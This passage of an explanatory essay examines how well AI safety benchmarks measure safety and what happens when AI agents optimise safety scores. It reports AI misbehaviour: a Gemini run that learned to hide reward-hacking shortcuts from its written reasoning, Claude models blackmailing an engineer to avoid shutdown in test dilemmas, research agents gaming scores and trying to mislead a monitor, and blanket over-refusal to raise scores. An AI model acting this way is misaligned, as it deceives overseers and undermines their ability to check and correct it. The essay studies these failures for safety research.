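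The strong but overconfident model easily beats the weak one because it is right more often, although its confidence is less trustworthy. But when researchers train the strong model to state its confidence accurately, the small improvement from 0.098 to 0.090 comes entirely from better calibration. The same could be true of other benchmarks with high correlations. They would be poor evidence that one company's model is safer than another's, but they might still be good evidence for a method tested on a single model, provided that the model's general capability stayed the same.

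### Does it matter if safety and capability improve together?

A trait can matter for safety and still improve with capability. If a medical chatbot recommends fewer dangerous doses, its users are safer, whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger training run. Ren and colleagues list several arguments of this kind. One is that people will need some way to supervise systems more capable than themselves, even if developing it resembles ordinary AI research. Another is that alignment deserves attention even if it has so far risen with capability, because a model in a new situation might remain capable without remaining aligned.

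They call such arguments "dubious" because equally plausible ones exist on the other side, and they want to settle the question by measurement. They reply that if dangerous behaviour will persist as models become more capable, then a benchmark on which capable models do well fails to capture that behaviour.

This is a good reply about the benchmarks but not about the research topics. The high correlation for QuALITY shows, as expected, that answering questions about long passages is a capability. But someone studying supervision might use the same questions to test whether a weak judge who hasn't read the passage can reach the right answer by listening to two stronger models argue. That experiment measures how much the debate helps the judge, which a correlation based on models' own QuALITY scores doesn't show.

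The correlations also don't show why safety and capability rise together. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, in which case safety research would account for part of the correlation. The paper's other measure, the correlation with computing used in training, doesn't solve this problem, because those companies can also afford the most computing.

A funder needs to know how much safer a method makes a model than it would otherwise have been. If models of a certain capability usually score 75% on a benchmark and one with a new kind of safety training scores 80%, at most 5 points can be attributed to the training. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would help people make this adjustment. They don't treat a low correlation as proof of quality, since a benchmark that measured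 nothing would have one too.

### What later work on validity has found

More recently, researchers have examined whether benchmarks measure the concept they are named after, known as construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from six major conferences and journals and examined 445 that presented benchmarks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The other 84% would have reported the 10-point gain in the opening example without mentioning that it might be 2 points. About 27% chose at least some of their questions because they were easy to obtain. Nearly all had some weakness in how they defined their concept, turned it into questions or supported their claims, according to the summary in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026).

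Those were mostly tests of capability, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of roughly 210 safety benchmarks, found similar problems. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. In 68%, the model answered only a single message. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can't show how a model behaves when a user keeps insisting or when it has to carry out a long task. The review also points out that the "correct" answer is typically the verdict of an automated grader, so a score used as a proxy for safety may itself depend on another proxy.

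Researchers can check a benchmark by comparing it with others that are supposed to measure the same thing, but those may be invalid too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) therefore compared groups within a set of 56 benchmarks. If the benchmarks work as intended, those for bias should rank models similarly to one another and differently from those for reasoning. But BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, which fits the earlier finding about its reading questions. This method can identify a benchmark that doesn't fit its group, but not a flaw that the whole group shares. If every bias benchmark used multiple-choice questions, for example, their rankings might agree because they all measured skill at multiple choice.

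A benchmark's name may also suggest a trait that doesn't exist. Researchers use HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to measure how readily a model refuses to do harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) starts from the principle that HarmBench can measure this tendency only if models have one. Suppose one model refuses to help with weapons but not fraud, and another does the reverse. Both might score 50%, but a single score for "refusal" would hide which harms each model refuses to help with.

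Safety benchmarks also disagree substantially with each other. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* objects that earlier studies mostly compared whole benchmarks, so their results couldn't show which part of the design caused the disagreement. Two benchmarks might rank models differently because they contain different requests, or because their graders use different definitions of harm. A disagreement between graders would be much easier to fix, since the developers could keep the requests and replace the grader.

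### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

All these problems can arise even if nobody is trying to raise a score. Training a model against a measure can make them worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. Google observed a clear example while developing its Gemini models.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well as the answers.

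According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model only by the words in its reasoning would have mistakenly thought it had improved greatly.

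If we treat the signs in the solutions as a count of shortcuts, and start from 100, the figures imply roughly this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts taken silently | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

So silent shortcuts became about four times as common, while the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall was in how often the words appeared, and the model may have used fewer of them each time it mentioned a shortcut.

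Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this is only one comparison, and the run was not used for any model Google released.

Besides producing a misleading number, training that targeted the measure made it worse for everyone who used it later. The share of shortcuts that someone could learn of by reading the reasoning fell from about 89% before training to about 64% afterwards.

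### Passing the test and failing the audit

Anthropic had a similar experience with a test of behaviour. In 2025 it found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from behaving this way. The main measure was how often a model misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

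Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in situations like the traps reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Changing the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much training data reduced it to about 1%.

Training on examples like the traps greatly improved results on the test. But it did not reduce misbehaviour on Kutasov and colleagues' held-out test, an automated audit that covered a much broader range of bad behaviour and was not used in optimisation. They consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. Anthropic had used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more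 often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from a different kind of training. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The AI in these conversations is never tempted to misbehave, so they look quite unlike the traps. Training on them still lowered the misbehaviour rate as much as training on the best examples that did resemble the traps, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best overall on an older version of the audit.

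A score of 1% can therefore mean different things depending on how a model got it. If a student practised on last year's exam and gets the same questions this year, a perfect mark is weak evidence of what the student knows. The advice-trained model was not trained on anything like the benchmark, so its score is much better evidence.

This evidence is imperfect, though. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their training data and tested each one on the traps. If a team tests 20 variants and keeps the best, part of the winner's advantage will be luck or a quirk of the test, even if none of the training examples resembles the test. The audit is a useful check on this, but only as long as nobody chooses methods by their audit results. It also covers a finite list of failures, and Anthropic describes evaluations such as Petri, its automated auditing tool, as "only proxies for real-world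 misalignment".

The early failure also shows why it matters that most safety benchmarks consist of single messages. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 had misbehaved mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it didn't carry over to a model that could send emails on its own.

### Should safety research have a number to improve?

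Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thinks at least one part of the field would benefit from a better number to aim at. In 2025, Marks proposed a measure of progress in alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals or bad behaviour. Researchers would build test models with known flaws and have AI agents try to find them. A new auditing tool would count as progress if the agents succeeded more often with it than without it.

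The proposal assumes that safety researchers have too little feedback. People who design training methods can check how well a model predicts text after a given amount of computing, and few of them waste time gaming that number. The feedback safety researchers get is mostly other people's reactions to their papers. Marks thinks that, as a result, a few influential people steer the field, newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which lines of research are succeeding. The proposal also assumes that a tool that helps find planted flaws will help find real ones.

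The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed little with one another, which supports the complaint about feedback. Planting flaws could settle some of the disputes that reviewers can't, because the correct answer is known in advance.

One critic replied that bad metrics are worse than none, because they give people confidence in the wrong direction. On this view, the most important advances in science change what scientists think is worth measuring, so nobody can choose the right measure beforehand. If physicists after Galileo had agreed on a number to improve, it would probably have had little to do with what Newton or Einstein later discovered. The critic thinks newcomers ought to be unsure what to work on, since the subject is confusing, and should try to understand misalignment better than anyone else instead of improving a score someone else designed. The critic also thinks good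 scientists get their feedback from whether their predictions come true, and don't need their colleagues' approval.

Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, and was not recommending metrics in general. Marks and the critic still disagree about whether this metric is good enough, and whether anyone understands the subject well enough to say. Marks argues that people with a real insight should be able to do something others can't, as physicists did when they built the atomic bomb. The critic can accept this and still doubt that researchers will know in advance which task to set.

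Marks acknowledged that the measure was not ready. Open-ended audits had only one good test model, which had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. Anthropic had used it both to develop its agents and to evaluate them. Running an agent on that model a hundred times would reduce the effect of luck but would show only how well a tool finds that one flaw. Another researcher doubted that small gains mattered much, since tools tend either to expose a flaw easily or not to help at all. A further objection was that even an agent that found every planted flaw might miss one that a model was deliberately hiding.

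Marks suggests improving the measure by running the agents on released models whose faults have since come to light, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. This would also help to settle the dispute. If the tools that did best on planted flaws also found the most real ones, Marks would have a strong case for using the measure to decide which tools to develop. If the two rankings had little in common, researchers who competed on planted flaws would be wasting their effort, as the critic fears. The test would need agents whose training data did not include reports of the faults.

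This comparison would not test the critic's broader claim about scientific progress. Someone would have to follow research that the measure ranked low or could not rank, and see whether it later led to better audits than the high-scoring work did. That could take years, and it would be possible only if funders kept paying for some of the low-scoring research in the meantime.

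## What happens when AI agents do safety research to raise a score?

Marks wanted a number that safety researchers could work to improve. In two experiments published in 2026, Anthropic gave such numbers to automated researchers, AI agents that propose research methods, test them and revise them based on the results. The agents raised the scores far above what human researchers had managed. They could also try many more methods than a person could, which gave them more chances to find either a good method or a flaw in the score.

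### Nine agents and one score

The first experiment, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A small teacher model labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and a student model about eight times larger had to learn as much as it could from those labels.

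The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

where the best accuracy is what the student achieves if it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

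Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the example, a student with a score of 0.23 is right 64.6% of the time, and one with a score of 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

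The agents' methods did less well on other tasks and on a larger model. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried a leading method, which had scored 0.78 in the experiment, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents started with, and a single trial isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

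Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one that scored highest, or they found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, so the student model no longer needed its teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

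Wen and colleagues also held out test questions that were deliberately unlike the training data. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited regularities did well on these questions too, because the same regularities appeared in both sets. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### The best of 150 methods

Keeping the highest score produces some false progress even if every agent follows the rules. Take a test of 200 questions, and suppose that every method would answer half of all such questions correctly in the long run. The standard error, or typical error of one method's score, is

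√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or about 3.5 points. Most methods will score between 46% and 54%. But if the errors are independent, the best of 150 methods will score about 59% on average, although it is no better than the rest. On a new set of questions, its expected score would be 50% again.

| Methods tested | Expected false lead of the best, 200 questions | Expected false lead of the best, 800 questions |
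|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,500 | 11.9 points | 5.9 points |

Most of the false lead comes from the first methods tried, so trying fewer methods reduces it less than one might hope. The best of 50 methods tested on 200 questions has a larger false lead than the best of 1,500 methods tested on 800 questions.

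The errors usually aren't independent, because all the methods answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every method's score without giving any of them a lead. If half the variance in the errors is shared, the false lead of the best of 150 methods falls from 9.4 points to about 6.6.

Methods also differ in real quality, so the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. If the real differences are as large as the errors, the scores have a reliability of 0.5, and on average half of the winner's lead over a typical method is luck. A university that submits the papers its own reviewers liked best overestimates their quality for the same reason.

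### Ten failures under stricter rules

The second experiment, published in August, was designed to make false gains much harder. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and revealing private information. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small, freely available model.

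Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, which it could not change after seeing the results. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the agent's code. Agents were not allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy a more capable model's answers. Every method then went through several checks.

| Check | How it worked | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
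| Combined score | Rewarded methods that improved all of three to five benchmarks | A flaw that the benchmarks had in common |
| Hidden test | Used a benchmark that the agents never saw | For two of the ten failures, a flaw in the visible benchmark, because the hidden test came from another part of it |
| Capability check | Rejected methods that clearly damaged knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following | Moderate damage, and any damage to other abilities |
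| Separate audit | Used Petri, in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour | Behaviour that the auditing model didn't provoke or recognise |

The combined score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

c = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

It then takes the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of c₁ × c₂ × c₃. A method that achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. A method that achieves 40% on all three scores 40%. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

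The best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden test to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which also improved. Luck may have inflated the hidden-test results, since they were used to choose the methods. The audit results played no part in that choice, and they showed less bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

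Luck can't explain most of this. If a model starts at 50%, 85% of the possible improvement is a gain of more than 42 points, far above the 9 points in the earlier example. Luck could explain a fair part of the smallest result, since 26% of the possible improvement is only 13 points, although combining several benchmarks reduces the effect of luck.

The audit also suggests that the agents could have stopped earlier. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the agents' ranking. Audit scores range from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

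| Method | Deception | Following instructions hidden in documents |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The methods near the top may have ranked there mainly by luck, they may have overfitted the benchmarks, or the audit may be unable to detect further progress. Four methods for each failure are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

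The capability check was looser than it sounds. A method failed only if the trained model's range of plausible scores lay entirely below the untrained model's, so a drop of 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them, although Anthropic summarised the results as improvement "without degrading capabilities". Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain all ten.

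In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent, and it trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the agent used Petri's audit as its score, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent check.

### One benchmark is not enough

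Chen and colleagues also tested what would happen if agents had only one benchmark to improve. One team worked on prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark the team was trying to improve, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that supposedly measure the same failure.

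They repeated the test on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to bypass its safeguards. Three teams each made clear progress on a different benchmark, but their winning methods had almost no effect on average on the tests they had not seen. The agents also found that a model could raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests achieved about 80% of the possible improvement, compared with about 29% for methods that passed.

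This is strong evidence for using several benchmarks, which take few resources compared with the research they protect. It also means that the main experiment's success depended on people having already built three to five reasonable tests for each failure.

### How much cheating was there?

After the experiment, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and identified 39, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 of the 39, an agent had run the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. One repeat run reached the top three in its ranking, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

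The true figure could be higher, because the monitor counted only the cheating it recognised. It relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where they tended to be open about what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but says this might not be true of future models. Google's accidental experiment showed that a model can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning.

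### Agents and 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150 an hour.

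The human researchers were at a large disadvantage because they wrote down an idea for Chen and colleagues to test and never saw a result. The agents could revise their ideas after every test, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the experiment as a direct comparison. They could have made it fair by letting the humans revise their methods too, or by having each agent submit a single untested idea.

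The most striking published figures further exaggerate the difference between the agents and the researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the researchers 20%. But 20% is the average for the human ideas, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. At least one person must therefore have proposed a very good method without running any experiments.

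Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The team suggests that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true when agents are choosing a method to improve an existing score. But people still chose the failures, the benchmarks, the hidden tests and the rules against cheating, and those choices largely determined whether a higher score meant anything.

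### Why errors might gather where nobody looks

A company that used such research to decide whether a new AI system was safe would need more than a set of scores. Someone would have to judge what all the results implied. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that if AI agents take over this work, they could produce safety assessments that are convincing but disastrously wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage them. The argument goes roughly like this:

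1. The research must end in an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be covertly pursuing aims of its own. A reassuring estimate is useful only if it is accurate.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would be reckless to give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happened. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results say about real behaviour.
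3. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and there is no answer key to correct it.
4. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors gather where reviewers are least likely to catch them.
5. Someone then has to combine many studies into one estimate. If the studies share a hidden mistake, the estimate can be badly overconfident.
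6. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Here, a company might release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to do so.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose an agent's reports each contain 20 errors, of which reviewers would notice ten. After training on the reviewers' feedback, the agent makes only two of the noticeable errors per report but still makes the other ten. The total has fallen from 20 to 12, but the number reviewers find has fallen from ten to two, so they may think the reports are five times better. The share of errors they miss has risen from half to five-sixths. If some errors make a report more persuasive, training could even make those more common.

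The fifth step is easy to underestimate. Suppose the risk looks like 50% at first and each of ten favourable studies halves the odds. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all depend on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none of them is informative if it is wrong. The risk is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even if every study was carried out correctly. Studies by copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

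Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why agents' mistakes may be hard to find. Agents can produce more work than people have time to read, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow. They may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, so the argument depends on the problem being worse with agents. That is plausible, because training can adjust an agent to its reviewers' preferences much more thoroughly than a career adjusts a person. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this, but they don't measure whether reviewers miss agents' errors more often than humans' errors.

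The August experiment can't settle the question, because methods survived on their benchmark scores and human approval played little part. Still, something similar happened. Agents given one benchmark improved almost nothing outside it, and the damage to instruction-following was mostly just small enough to pass the capability check. In a larger run on ten failures at once, the highest-scoring method got 48.0 but failed the check for refusing harmless requests. The best method that passed got 21.6, and it passed only barely. When agents search hard for a high score, the surviving methods will often be ones that barely pass the checks.

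Encouragingly, extra benchmarks exposed these problems, and using several benchmarks together largely prevented the worst of them. This only works for failures that somebody already knows how to measure, so Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to those. If a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, there is no score for agents to improve or for reviewers to check.

### Can further experiments catch the errors?

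Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) takes a more hopeful view of a large part of the field. It divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, they only need to check whether a number goes up. In ordinary empirical science, they have to interpret results, but their interpretations lead to predictions that others can test. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often disagree for a very long time.

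Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build agents that do reliable work in fields such as biology, so they will probably put a lot of effort into checking that work. Carlsmith suggests automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. For instance, agents could run many experiments on whether a debate between two AI models helps a less knowledgeable judge.

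The April experiment partly supports this view. A score of 0.97 looked like a nearly complete solution, but further tests quickly showed that some of the leading methods failed on coding or on a larger model. Nobody was harmed, and the researchers learned something about when the methods work.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that putting the evidence together into a case for safety is partly conceptual, and worries most about conceptual work. They disagree mainly over how cleanly the empirical part can be separated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a technical task, such as having agents search a model for bad behaviour, involves many small judgements about what to look for and how to interpret a conversation. A bad judgement matters less if a later experiment will reveal it before somebody relies on it. That seems likely if the claim is that a method reduces jailbreaks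 in today's models, but much less likely if the claim is about a future system that nobody can yet test.

### When the original authors are the judges

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how agents do without a score to guide them. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it was built for. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, and wrote a paper, which an author of the original study then reviewed.

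Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing systems, but their judgement was much worse. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and drew broad conclusions from the failures. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

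Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents were too willing to give up an attractive claim when the data went against it. AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, and the agents' own review system never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. One outside AI reviewer did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

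Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from borderline, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

For now, an expert who has spent months on a question can easily see what is wrong with an agent's answer. That may not last if developers start to train agents on such verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that training agents on the verdicts of a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress. If the reviewer had blind spots, the same training would create the pressure that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. This study doesn't show how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer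 that rejected everything would have been right both times.
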